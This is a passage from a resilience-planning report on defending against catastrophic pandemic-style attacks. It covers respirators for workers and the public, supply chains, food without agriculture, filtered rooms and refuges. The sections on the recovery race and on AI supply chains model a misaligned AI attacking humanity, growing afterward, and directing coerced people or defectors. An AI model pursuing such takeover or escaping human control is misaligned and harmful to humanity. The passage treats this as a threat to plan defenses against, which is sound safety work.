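The researchers chose these measures by reviewing the literature, interviewing eight people and comparing options in a workshop, so the list reflects informed judgment and has not been tested as a program. The case for the measures on shared air and crews is the clearest, because they still help when masks leak. One study they cite found that sharing tasks among existing staff at the peak of an epidemic, instead of hiring replacements, could double the available labor by keeping new infections out. This works only if employers have already trained staff to do each other's jobs.

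### When nobody notices the infection

These measures depend on people knowing there is a threat. In the Stealth scenario, 30 million respirators could go unused while the infection spread. Gopal and colleagues therefore put early detection first. They propose checking wastewater at travel hubs for anything that is rapidly becoming more common, using the kind of broad genetic monitoring that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues favor.

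People would also have to believe the warning. If nobody is in the hospital, few employers will want to pay for masks and separate shifts, and few workers will wear a respirator all day. Gopal and colleagues suggest recruiting in advance respected scientists and doctors who could assess a threat within days. They add that other people would notice if the armed forces ordered soldiers and their families to take strict precautions.

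The benefits of funding detection and respirators therefore depend on each other. A planner who has not paid for detection should assume that the respirator stockpile will help against an obvious outbreak but do little against a disease that spreads unnoticed.

### How the attacker changes the weight

Protecting essential workers makes it easier for a government to refuse a coercer's demand. In the earlier example of a reliable weapon, refusing gave the government a 20 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $200 billion. Suppose $700 billion of that loss came from understaffed ports, factories and utilities. If protected workers could keep them all running, the loss would fall to $300 billion and the expected cost of refusing to $60 billion, so the government could refuse many more demands. It should also hold public exercises, because a coercer who expects power cuts and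 shortages may not be convinced just because the government has bought protective equipment.

Planning against coercion would require a different list of workers, however. A state that wants to delay military reinforcements would target port, rail and airfield staff. Mulhall and colleagues' low count includes only a fifth of essential transport, warehouse and delivery workers, because it is based on keeping people fed. A planner worried about coercion should start with the services whose interruption would give the attacker what it wants.

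Protecting essential workers matters less when the attacker wants mass casualties, at least at first. Thirty million workers are about 9 percent of the US population, so protecting only them leaves most potential victims exposed. Masks for everyone else could save more lives. But an attack severe enough to stop essential services would also kill people through hunger, unsafe water and untreated illness, and protecting workers is most valuable when it prevents those deaths. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that 3 billion people would starve if the world lost the workers who make and distribute industrial fertilizer.

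A smaller attack would probably not endanger water and power supplies, so nurses and ambulance crews should receive respirators before power plant operators. Gopal and colleagues propose the opposite order for a Wildfire.

Worker protection deserves the most weight in planning for a disabling attack, where what survivors can do matters more than how many there are. Essential workers' skills take years to replace, and without those workers there would be little industry left to restart.

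Protecting workers in one country may not be enough to keep its industries running, since they depend on parts and materials from many others. Wiblin suggested there might be a billion essential workers worldwide. Respirators for all of them would cost $10 billion at $10 each, or $500 million a year if they lasted 20 years. Most respirators come from China and the United States, so other countries would be wise to buy theirs before an attack, while those two are still willing to sell.

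## Keeping industry running after an attack

Industry needs power, materials and parts as well as staff. For example, a water plant cannot run without chemicals, even if its workers are fully protected. Keeping industry running is also a different aim from keeping people alive. A country with plenty of stored grain but no working factories could feed its people for a year or two, but they would then starve. If it kept its power stations, fertilizer plants and machine shops going, it could grow more food, make more respirators and repair broken equipment.

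An earlier version of the ALLFED worker study, *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, cites an estimate that yields of major crops would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year without industrial agriculture, not counting the effect of any farm labor shortage. It also cites research suggesting that losing industry for a year could cause famine even in the United States.

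### Finding the critical chain

A planner can start with an essential, such as clean water, list everything that must be delivered to keep it available, and then do the same for each item on the list. Governments already have a rough map of these dependencies in input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize.

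The most recent detailed US tables cover 402 industries but describe the economy of 2017. They also record purchases in dollars, so a cheap input can look unimportant even if nothing works without it.

Florida's water utilities ran short of one such input, liquid oxygen, during COVID-19. In August 2021 the mayor of Orlando asked residents to stop watering their lawns and washing their cars because the liquid oxygen the city used to treat its water was going to hospitals, as Schneider (2021) reported in *Florida mayor urges water limits because of COVID-19 surge*. The utility expected only half its usual shipments, according to *With virus cases down, Tampa and Orlando resume usual water use*. The Tampa Water Department, which used oxygen to make the disinfectant ozone, switched to chlorine, and its director said the city was fortunate to have been able to switch quickly. A regional supplier,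 Tampa Bay Water, blamed a shortage of drivers as well as hospital demand, as Florida Politics reported in *Tampa Bay Water alters water treatment due to lack of liquid oxygen*.

A list of a water plant's suppliers would have included oxygen, but it would not have shown that hospitals would need the same oxygen in the same week. Planners therefore have to ask who else will want each input during the emergency. For the main services, a first version of the chain might look like this:

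| Service | Needs | What fails without it | What buys time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fuel, control-room staff, transformers | Almost everything else | Rationing plans, spare transformers |
| Water treatment | Power, chemicals, drivers | Hospitals, food processing, homes | A second treatment method |
| Fuel | Refineries, pipelines, power | Transport, farming, backup generators | Reserves, priority contracts |
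| Food | Fertilizer, fuel, processing workers | The whole workforce | Stored crops |
| Transport | Fuel, drivers, vehicle parts | Deliveries to every other service | Trained replacement drivers |
| Filters | Filter material, factories, power | Safe work during an outbreak | Reusable respirators, stored filters |
| Medicines | Ingredients, clean water, refrigeration | Treatment for patients, including workers | Stocks, alternative drugs |

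For each input, the planner then compares how long the stock would last with how long it would take to restore the supply or switch to a substitute. The service stops if the stock runs out first. Tampa could switch quickly to chlorine, and Orlando made its stock last longer by asking people to use less water.

Some industries depend on each other in a loop, which makes them hard to restart. Data centers need electricity, their backup generators need fuel, and the companies that deliver the fuel need working communications. In the second quarter of 2020, communications outages caused by a lack of power were 69 percent more common than a year earlier, according to a study that Mulhall and colleagues cite. They add that operators without priority fuel contracts might not be able to refuel their generators after a catastrophe.

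### Does one failure always spread?

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) warns that a disruption at one point in the food system could affect all of it, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that interconnection alone does not prove that a failure will spread. Alternative suppliers, spare capacity and skilled staff can all contain it.

A real test began in late February 2026, when war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a third of its traded urea, a nitrogen fertilizer (Global Issues, *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade*, 2026). Early data showed a 95 percent drop in natural gas exports. By June, costs were rising for hospitals, farmers and manufacturers (Davis, Edmondson and colleagues, *Escassez global de suprimentos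 se agrava, ameaçando empregos e crescimento*, 2026).

Yet in July, *Why the Iran war hasn’t caused a global oil crisis — yet* (Bittle, 2026) reported that the world had found ways to manage without the strait's crude oil, although experts doubted that this could last. In September, *A critical pipeline that helped cushion the Hormuz shock just shut* (Tai, 2026) described the loss of one of those workarounds. That month, the food policy institute IFPRI still saw a "mixed picture" for fertilizer prices and supplies in *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026).

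The crisis is good evidence that a rich network of suppliers can absorb the loss of one major route for months. It is weaker evidence about a severe pandemic, which could keep home the engineers, sailors and traders who arranged the workarounds.

### Spare parts and emergency production

Spare parts keep a system running until a factory can deliver replacements. A system with N machines, of which a share f fails each year, needs about N × f × L spares if a replacement takes L years to arrive. For example, a water network with 1,000 pumps, 5 percent of which fail each year, needs 25 spares if new pumps take six months to arrive, but 100 if an attack stretches the wait to two years. A stock that seems ample in normal times may therefore run out early in a long emergency. Planners should give priority to parts that are slow to make and have no substitute, such as large transformers, since sudden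 changes in electricity demand can also overload them.

Emergency production means converting existing factories to make whatever is running out. During COVID-19, a Ford parts plant began making ventilators within a month and had produced 50,000 within five months (Richards 2025, *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*). Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that fully retooling an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, while building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. Starting a whole industry takes even longer. The United States needed four years to build up synthetic rubber production during the Second World War, even with enormous government funding.

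These estimates show how large a stockpile has to be. If stored filters would last six months and converting a factory to make more would take eight, workers would go two months without new filters. The planner could buy more filters, or pay the factory to prepare drawings and tools and do a trial run in advance, so that the conversion takes six months.

The plan also has to cover every component, because a shortage of one can limit output of the finished product. According to Denain and Rivière's work on robots, manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, far more than robots would need, but the existing supply of certain precision gears would limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. Filters and medicines may have similar bottlenecks, and a planner who funds only final assembly could miss them.

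Factories converted to make protective equipment can also spread disease. In 2020, textile finishing mills, which might be converted this way, recorded 36.6 viral infections per 10,000 full-time workers, compared with 7.9 in the industry that already made the equipment. Mulhall and colleagues conclude that such factories may need better safety measures before they switch.

### Food if farms fail

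Crops would keep growing during an outbreak that spreads from person to person, so the cheapest way to protect the food supply is to keep farm workers healthy and supplied with fuel and fertilizer. Mirror bacteria might also threaten plants, which would be much harder to deal with. Richards examined the extreme case, in which every crop in the United States dies at once and trade stops.

American food stocks are lowest in September, just before the main harvests. Even then they could feed the country for about 22 months if people wasted less, ate an average of 2,100 calories a day and stopped giving edible crops to animals or turning them into fuel. In December they would last almost 70 months. Most other large countries store much less food per person.

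Growing crops indoors would not fill the gap. Under artificial light, it would take about seven times all the electricity the United States generates. Richards finds that the best option is to grow edible bacteria on natural gas, which companies already do to make animal feed. Feeding the whole country this way would use about 16 percent of its natural gas and 6 percent of its electricity. It would also take more than 700 new plants, at a cost of about $530 billion. Money and materials are less of a problem than time:

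| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Food stocks last, if the disaster strikes in September | About 22 |
| Stocks last with extra fishing and sugar made from wood | About 26 |
| First gas-fed plant starts up, on a normal schedule | Almost 50 |
| First plant starts up, on an emergency schedule | 28.8 |
| Plant starts up on an emergency schedule, with builders who have done it before | 22.4 |

Only experienced builders would finish the plants before food ran out, and only if fish or wood provided extra food. Building one full-size plant in advance would cost about $750 million, or 0.14 percent of the full program, and could save more than six months in an emergency. The plant could produce animal feed for sale in the meantime. Raising September crop stocks by a quarter would make food last about five months longer.

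Richards warns that some assumptions behind the emergency schedule are probably too optimistic for building hundreds of plants at once. The scenario also assumes that people and infrastructure are unharmed. If illness among builders made construction take a quarter longer, it would last 28 months instead of 22.4, and even the extended food supply would run out before the plants were finished. Current gas-fed bacteria also do not provide a complete diet. García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger (2024) find in *Food Without Agriculture* that non-agricultural methods can supply all the essential macronutrients, amino acids and vitamins, but nobody has shown that a country could scale up enough of them in two years.

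Richards concludes that some countries may be close to being able to survive almost any agricultural disaster "as long as modern industry remains intact." Food reserves keep people alive while industry builds a replacement for farming, so buying grain but neglecting power and construction would mostly postpone the famine.

### Spreading capacity across countries

Having the same factory in two countries is much safer than splitting one production process between them. Suppose each country has a 30 percent chance of losing its factory in an attack, and the risks are independent. If either factory can make the finished product, production stops only if both are lost, which has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, chance of happening. If one makes filter material and the other turns it into filters, losing either stops production, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. Global trade has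 often split production this way because specialization is cheaper.

A pandemic would also make the risks less independent, since it could reach both countries at once. Places that can keep a disease out are therefore valuable backups, and New Zealand is one candidate. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025), in *New government document on hazards*, want it to be able to close its borders quickly and to have protective equipment for the workers who supply food and run the grid. They also warn that a catastrophe could cut off its imported liquid fuel. Without diesel, New Zealand might feed its own people but export very little, even if it kept the disease out.

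Full self-sufficiency would be too expensive for most countries. A more realistic goal is for several friendly countries to be able to make the few items whose absence would halt the rest of the supply chain, and to agree in advance how to share them. Countries might break those agreements in a crisis, so each one still needs enough stock to outlast an export ban.

### The recovery race

Unlike most attackers, a misaligned AI might become stronger while its victims rebuild. *Extinction Attacks* describes a race between such an AI's growth and human recovery.

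Suppose an attack leaves humanity with 20 units of industrial capacity and the AI with 5. The AI's capacity doubles every six months and humanity's every two years. If H and A are the two starting capacities, and h and a are the doubling times in years, the AI draws level after

t = log₂(H ÷ A) ÷ (1/a − 1/h)

Here log₂(20 ÷ 5) is 2, and 1/0.5 − 1/2 is 1.5, so the AI draws level after 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33 years. If better defenses had left humanity with 80 units, it would take 2.67 years. Four times as much surviving industry only doubles the time, because the AI's growth compounds. Other changes can be worth more:

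| Change to the example | Years until the AI draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Humanity's capacity doubles every year | 2.0 |
| Humanity starts with 80 units | 2.67 |
| AI's capacity doubles only once a year | 4.0 |
| AI cannot grow for the first two years | 4.0 |

The AI's six-month doubling time is faster than most of the evidence supports. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year, or more slowly with construction delays included. *The industrial explosion* also estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025. Both annual estimates assume current technology, which a very capable AI might improve on.

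The formula treats all capacity as interchangeable, although 20 units of factories without electricity could produce almost nothing. It also assumes that human capacity starts growing immediately, when it might keep falling for months as spare parts run out. Finally, it leaves out the capacity needed to feed survivors. If feeding them took 15 of the 20 units, humanity would have only 5 left for anything else, and the AI would match that from the first day.

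Catching up would not guarantee victory, either. People could find the AI and shut it down while they were still ahead. If that took two years, they would finish in time with 80 units but not with 20. The extra time is valuable only if people use it for work like this, so a recovery plan should include the investigators and engineers who would do it.

### Should AI supply chains keep needing people?

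In the example, delaying the AI's growth by two years helps more than having four times as much industry survive. *Extinction Attacks* proposes making AI supply chains more reliant on human labor before any attack, to create such a delay. This could deter an attack as well as slow the AI afterward, but companies have strong reasons to automate that labor.

AI systems already depend on people, without any policy requiring it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10 percent, because robots break down, cost a lot to repair and lack human dexterity. He also emphasizes that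 chip workers rely on know-how that isn't written down. Cotra replies that automating their work would be profitable, since AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make.

A rule requiring human labor would cost little for decades if Lee is right, because companies would need the workers anyway, but it would soon begin to constrain them and become expensive if Cotra is right. Binder argues that a country that banned automation would lose factories to other countries, and that a rival with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would have four times the production. A country that acted alone could therefore become weaker without making AI any more dependent on people. The main chip-producing countries would have to act together, and each would be tempted to cheat.

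With a narrower rule, governments could in principle keep a few human jobs in chipmaking and data centers while allowing most of the growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But the fewer people an AI needs, the easier they are to control. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory direct people through cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Human jobs would be a better safeguard if they were numerous, skilled and spread across many countries.

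The protection could also disappear without anyone noticing. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes "adequacy," when machines can just barely keep an industry going alone, from "parity," when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. An AI considering an attack might need only adequacy. At that point, people would still be making the industry far more productive, so companies would have no reason to replace them and nobody would see the machines run it alone.

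Planners should not rely on the AI supply chain's dependence on human workers as a main defense, but some related measures are cheap enough to be worth adopting, such as manual power switches at data centers and a yearly estimate of how long that supply chain could run unattended. Any rule requiring human labor should apply only to the AI supply chain, so that waterworks and food plants can still automate.

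### What each attacker gains from stopped factories

A coercive attacker can use factory shutdowns to put pressure on a government. The government mainly needs to outlast the crisis, so stocks and substitutes matter more than the ability to rebuild. In the earlier example of a state that needs three weeks to seize territory, a month's supply of fuel and spare parts at the ports could defeat the plan, while a food plant that takes two years to build would come too late to help.

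If an attacker wants mass casualties, industry matters to the extent that it prevents deaths. After an attack on one region, the rest of the country could usually send food, medicine and repair crews, so direct protection from infection should come first. Emergency production of filters and drugs should get some of the budget, and much more if the disease could spread widely enough to cause hunger.

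Planning for a disabling attack should give the most weight to industry, especially if the attacker can grow afterward. If a country takes ten years instead of five to rebuild after a terrorist attack, the delay does harm but does not help the terrorists win. An AI that doubled its capacity every year, however, would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. Against such an attacker, planners should first fund whatever speeds up recovery, such as electricity, machine tools and the people who can build more of both. If the AI could not grow without human workers, most of this extra urgency would disappear, although survivors would still need industry to feed themselves.

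## Protecting the general population

Essential workers make up about 9 percent of the US population. A government could offer the other 310 million people anything from stay-at-home advice to filtered shelters, at very different prices. Vaccines and drugs might eventually end the emergency, but people would have to survive until these were available.

| Measure | What it protects against | How soon it could reach people | US cost | What is untested |
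|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying home with supplies | Human-to-human threats | At once, if the supplies are already there | $68 billion, if three months of food cost $200 a person | Whether people would stay in long enough |
| A respirator for everyone | Anything inhaled, once people know about it | One to two weeks by mail | $3.4 billion at a target price | Price, shelf life, fit on children |
| Filtered homes | Mainly environment-to-human threats | Two weeks, as a goal | $5–10 million a year for research, plus materials that many homes already contain | Nearly everything outside small trials |
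| Vaccines and drugs | One disease or a group of related ones | Months to years | Often billions per product | Whether they would work against a new pathogen |

### When staying home is enough

Staying home stops a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because an infected household can then pass it only to its own members. If four people in a home catch it one after another and each is infectious for 10 days, transmission ends within 40 days. Homes would not need filtered air, because the pathogen would not blow in through a window. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that, for a while, such an outbreak would basically require only protective equipment for people who go out.

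If a pathogen spreads to people from the environment, an ordinary home will let in contaminated air. Waiting does not help, because soil, dust or infected plants might remain a source of infection for years.

Good advice for one kind of threat could therefore be dangerous for the other. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) describes a university that raised ventilation in its classrooms to 14 or 15 air changes an hour during a tuberculosis outbreak. Infections among close contacts fell by 97 percent. If the outdoor air were contaminated, the same ventilation would bring the pathogen indoors. A government has to know which kind of threat it faces before it tells people what to do.

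Food is the main expense. At a hypothetical $200 a person for three months, a national supply would cost 20 times as much as $10 respirators for everyone. Households that can afford to store food they would eat anyway lose only perhaps $10 a year in interest on $200. But many people have no spare money or storage space, and some live in nursing homes, prisons or crowded apartments, where staying in does not keep them away from others.

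### A respirator for every American

Buying one $10 respirator for each of 340 million people would cost $3.4 billion. Spread over a 20-year shelf life, that is $170 million a year, or 50 cents a person. Snyder-Beattie thinks any rational national security official should want this. He calls the respirators two orders of magnitude cheaper than missile defense, on which the United States spends roughly $10 billion a year. At $10 each they would be about 59 times cheaper, and a hundredfold difference would require a price of about $6.

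As with the workers' stockpile, the $10 is a target, not the current price of about $50, and the 20-year life needs more testing and may turn out to be nearer 10. The yearly cost depends heavily on both numbers:

| Price per respirator | 20-year life | 10-year life |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (target) | $170 million | $340 million |
| $50 (recent price) | $850 million | $1.7 billion |

The highest figure is 10 times the lowest but only about a sixth of the missile defense budget. None of the figures includes storage, delivery or replacement filters. Babies and small children can't wear adult respirators, so a program that covered everyone would need other equipment for them.

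The Postal Service usually delivers 24 million packages a day. At that rate, delivering 340 million separate packages of respirators would take 14 days, even if it carried nothing else. Sending one package to each of about 130 million households would take five and a half days. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about 25-fold in 14 days and 3.5-fold in five and a half. Handing out the respirators years in advance would avoid the delay, but people would lose some of them.

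Respirators would also do little against a secret release of a non-contagious agent over a city, because most victims would inhale it before anyone knew to put on a respirator.

### Would people wear them?

During COVID-19, some people wore masks below their noses and others refused to wear them. Snyder-Beattie expects more people to wear masks properly if a disease is deadlier. He argues that COVID-19 was deadly enough to kill many people but not to make populations accept drastic measures. SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, was roughly 10 times as deadly, and places such as South Korea contained it.

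This is plausible, but he offers no data on how mask-wearing changes with lethality. SARS was also easier to contain because patients were most infectious after they became visibly ill. The first months of COVID-19 were a poor test of people's willingness to wear masks, because many who wanted a good mask could not buy one.

Fear would probably improve compliance most if a disease killed quickly and visibly. It would help much less if symptoms appeared late, or before an attack had happened. The American civilian smallpox vaccination program of 2003 reached less than a tenth of its goal while the threat was hypothetical. Lerner and colleagues warn that asking people to wear masks as a permanent precaution could lead to widespread noncompliance and harm education, mental health and the economy. Elastomeric respirators are also tiring to wear. They muffle speech and collect moisture, and Snyder-Beattie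 says that health workers dislike how frightening they look.

The compliance a government needs depends on how contagious the disease is. Let R be the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody wore a mask, and let w be the share of people who always wear a respirator around others. If the respirators filter breath in both directions, nearly all the remaining spread is among people without them, and each infected person in that group infects about R × (1 − w) others. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, which requires w to be greater than 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, more than two-thirds of people would have to wear respirators, and if R is 10, more than 90 percent would.

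A leaky respirator is much better than none. With an R of 10, if a tenth of the population went without respirators, each infected person among them would infect about one other. If that tenth wore badly fitting respirators that gave tenfold protection in each direction, the number would fall to about 0.01. A public campaign should therefore prioritize getting a respirator onto every face over perfect fit. This calculation leaves out meals and other times when people take their respirators off together, so people would also need to avoid company when their respirators are off.

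Cleaning the air in shared buildings avoids much of the compliance problem because the equipment works without occupants having to do anything. Lerner and colleagues recommend portable air cleaners and ultraviolet lamps that shine across the upper part of a room, for places where most occupants regularly spend more than a small part of their day. But equipment that runs every day has to be cheaper and safer than emergency equipment, and owners may stop maintaining it after several years without an attack.

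### Turning a bedroom into a cleanroom

Even people with good respirators must take them off to eat, drink and sleep, so they would need a room with clean air if the outdoor air were contaminated. Snyder-Beattie's team wants ordinary households to be able to turn a bedroom into such a room with fans, filters, tape and other common materials. The team aims to produce a tested guide by the end of 2027 that lets untrained people cut particle concentrations at least a thousandfold for at least a week.

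Results so far fall far short of a thousandfold reduction. In rough trials, colleagues used tape and towels to reduce the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold. CDC's *The Effectiveness of DIY Air Filtration Units* reports that homemade fan-and-filter units reduced aerosol exposure by up to 73 percent, a protection factor of about 3.7, in a room set up like a poorly ventilated classroom. Portland State University's *The Cocoon* describes an even simpler cleaner, a sleeve of household fabric attached to a box fan. Both devices clean air already in the room, which is the wrong approach for a reduction that large.

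Suppose unfiltered outdoor air replaces a room's air L times an hour and a cleaner filters it K times an hour. The indoor concentration settles at about L ÷ (L + K) of the outdoor concentration. If L is 0.5 and K is 5, the indoor concentration is one-eleventh of the outdoor level. With L still at 0.5, the cleaner would have to filter the room's air about 500 times an hour to reach one-thousandth. Sealing most of the leaks, so that L falls to 0.05, would lower the concentration to about one-hundredth with K still at 5.

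Positive pressure works much better. A fan pushes outdoor air into the room through a filter, and the extra pressure makes air flow out through any remaining cracks instead of in, so nearly all the air inside has passed through the filter. A HEPA filter, which removes at least 99.97 percent of particles, could in theory give a protection factor of about 3,300.

Snyder-Beattie says that about 60 percent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and that people might improvise filters from fiberglass insulation. *Surviving mirror life*, a manual by a specialist who has sealed leaks in about 2,000 buildings, adds that many countries and US states require leakage tests, so inspectors know fairly well where buildings leak. Laboratories already keep mice without immune systems alive in rooms protected by plastic sheeting, filters and careful habits. But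 laboratory staff have training and proper equipment, and nobody has shown that frightened families could do the same with improvised equipment such as a leaf blower.

Protection would also fall if residents let in outdoor air when they entered or left. In a home with five filtered air changes an hour, four entries or exits a day, each replacing a tenth of the indoor air, would lower the average protection factor from 3,300 to about 275. A power cut would be worse. With the fan off and L at 0.5, the indoor concentration would reach almost 40 percent of the outdoor level within an hour. Residents of filtered homes therefore depend on power workers and need respirators as a backup.

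A factor of 1,000 also might not be enough. That depends on how much of the pathogen is in the air and how little of it can cause an infection, and nobody knows either number for mirror bacteria.

### Disinfectant vapors

Glycol vapors might protect people in rooms they can't seal. Propylene glycol and triethylene glycol are cheap chemicals that theaters use in fog machines, and they can kill airborne microbes at concentrations too low to see. The vapor condenses on or dissolves into the droplets that carry a pathogen, and the concentrated glycol then damages the pathogen's membrane or proteins. Treating 1,000 square feet with triethylene glycol would cost roughly 10 to 50 cents a day. Snyder-Beattie says the United States already makes enough triethylene glycol, mostly for processing natural gas, to treat all of its industrial floor space and some of its homes.

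There is good laboratory evidence that triethylene glycol vapor inactivates airborne microbes. In EPA's *Results for Aerosol Treatment Technology Evaluation with Grignard Pure* (2021), researchers sprayed a harmless virus into a 3,000-cubic-foot chamber with and without a triethylene glycol product, then sampled the air for 90 minutes. *Glycol vapor pathogen disinfection* (Siddiqui and Pannu, 2026) reports that in tests of this kind, the vapor reduced live virus in the air by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The test virus lacks a fatty outer envelope, which should make it harder to kill than influenza or coronaviruses. *Inactivation of airborne pathogen surrogates by triethylene glycol* (Desai, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vapor worked within minutes against a broad range of test microbes.

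Conditions in homes are less favorable for the vapor than those in test chambers. The EPA researchers let in no outside air, but air constantly leaves a house, taking vapor with it, and the air that replaces it brings in more of the pathogen. Snyder-Beattie cites studies from the 1940s that found a 10,000-fold reduction, but he expects only about 30-fold in real buildings. Siddiqui and Pannu note that humidity and temperature also affect how well the vapor works, and that the evidence for spores is limited. In one set of tests under office-like conditions, the vapor worked less well with more efficient air filters, so a household that used both might get less protection than it expected.

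It is also unclear whether the vapor is safe over long periods. Desai and colleagues point to animal studies that found no systemic harm at much higher concentrations, and to an occupational safety threshold of 10 milligrams per cubic meter. Siddiqui and Pannu are more cautious. Theater workers' average exposure was only 0.49 milligrams per cubic meter, yet some had irritated throats, and those closest to the fog machines had poorer lung function. EPA's tests used 1.2 to 1.5 milligrams per cubic meter, about three times that average, and a family at home would breathe the vapor day and night. That risk would be easy to accept to avoid a deadly infection, but using the vapor as an everyday precaution would be much harder to justify.

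### What Finland and Switzerland have built

Finland and Switzerland have civil-defense shelters with room for nearly all of their residents, designed for chemical and biological attack as well as bombs. These programs show that a rich country can build protected space for almost its whole population if it makes shelters a normal part of construction. But the two countries hold only about 0.2 percent of the world's people, and the shelters would protect them only as long as the food lasted.

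Shelters of this kind work better against threats that spread from the environment to people than against those that spread from person to person. With a contagious disease, moving hundreds of people into one sealed space could be worse than leaving them at home, since one infected person might expose everyone else.

Countries without such shelters could not catch up quickly. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* gives an optimistic price for a small purpose-built shelter. At $10,000 each, shelters for 130 million American households would cost $1.3 trillion, nearly 400 times as much as $10 respirators for every American. This makes research on improvised cleanrooms attractive despite weak results so far.

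### Waiting for vaccines and drugs

A good vaccine would let people take off their respirators and leave their filtered rooms, and it would require much less daily effort than any physical defense. But it would take time to develop. Regulators first authorized COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. Swett and Patel note in *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* that new medical countermeasures often take years to develop and cost billions of dollars.

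Governments can shorten the wait by buying products in advance, but only for threats they have already thought of. After September 11, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. Those doses would be invaluable in a smallpox attack but useless in most others. Swett and Patel complain that US law restricts hundreds of millions of dollars a year to an outdated list of threats, and that the federal program for advanced research and development does not cover air filters, glycol vapors and better respirators. They want Congress to remove the restriction.

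The supply of existing drugs might also be too small. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the entire US production of antibiotics, including those for farm animals, could protect only about 10 percent of the population against mirror bacteria. People would have to take the drugs every day, perhaps for life, and a failure at one factory could be fatal.

### Is it fair to protect only workers?

A stockpile for 30 million workers would leave 310 million people without respirators, many of whom would have helped pay for the stockpile through their taxes. Wealthier people could buy their own for $50 each, so those left unprotected would be mostly poor. Covering everyone would have cost 50 cents per person per year, and the government would have trouble justifying its decision not to do so.

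The usual defense of a workers-only respirator stockpile is that it benefits everyone. A power plant operator gets a respirator because other people need electricity and because the job exposes the operator to danger on their behalf. This is a good argument when respirators are scarce. Fairness is also better judged by the risk each person still faces than by who receives a respirator. A retired couple with a full pantry may be safer at home without respirators than the operator is at work with one.

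By that standard, people who can't isolate safely, including residents of nursing homes and crowded apartments, should come soon after the workers. The case for covering everyone is much stronger with an environment-to-human threat, because no ordinary home would be safe and most people would have to go outside occasionally.

Protecting everyone could also help keep workers on the job. A worker who has a respirator but whose children have none may stay home to look after them, or give the respirator away. In a contagious outbreak, the family can at least isolate at home, but if the air itself were dangerous, the worker might reasonably want to stay with them to seal windows and watch the fan. Housing workers on site would not solve this, since few would agree to leave an unprotected family behind. Nobody knows how much family protection would improve attendance, but covering everyone at $10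 each would add only $3.1 billion to the cost of a workers' stockpile, and it would protect workers' families without the government having to identify them.

### How the attacker changes the weight

Protecting the general population matters most against an attacker who wants mass casualties, because most potential victims are not essential workers. Respirators for everyone could prevent a very large number of deaths from a contagious disease, since officials would usually have some warning before it reached most people. But if a non-contagious agent were released suddenly, drugs that work after exposure and filters that are already running would save more lives than respirators.

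When an attacker's goal is coercion, the main benefit of protecting the general population is a calmer public. In the earlier example, protecting workers cut the loss from an attack to $300 billion, so refusing the demand had an expected cost of $60 billion. If panic made leaders act as though the loss would be $900 billion, refusing would seem to cost $180 billion, and they might give in to a demand they should have rejected. People with respirators at home have less reason to panic. The government should distribute respirators well before any crisis, because a sudden national delivery during one could cause the alarm it was meant to prevent.

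The choice is harder for a disabling attack. The extra $3.1 billion for the American public could instead buy either $10 respirators for 310 million essential workers abroad (almost a third of the world's total, by Wiblin's rough guess) or four of the gas-fed food plants that Richards studied. Those purchases may achieve more if the aim is to keep humanity able to resist and rebuild. But industry also needs people to replace workers who die, and an environment-to-human pathogen would kill workers at home if nobody had learned to protect homes. Cleanroom research costs so little that it should not wait for this decision.

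## Deciding whether to build refuges

A refuge holds so few people that it is worth building only if its occupants would survive when everyone else died, or could rebuild when other survivors could not.

A planner can estimate the benefit by multiplying five chances, each of which assumes the ones before it:

- Nobody outside could carry on without the refuge.
- People get inside in time.
- They can stay until it is safe to leave.
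- There are enough of them to rebuild.
- The attacker cannot reach them.

If these chances were 10, 80, 50, 50 and 90 percent (invented numbers), the refuge would have a 1.8 percent chance of making the difference in a very severe attack. If the attacker hunted for survivors and the last of the five chances fell to 10 percent, the refuge's chance would fall to 0.2 percent.

### Would anyone survive without one?

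*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) argues that purpose-built refuges would add little in most disasters. Some disasters, such as a runaway AI, could destroy any shelter ("overkill"). Others, such as earthquakes, leave plenty of people to rebuild ("underkill"). Still others do environmental damage that would outlast any shelter's supplies.

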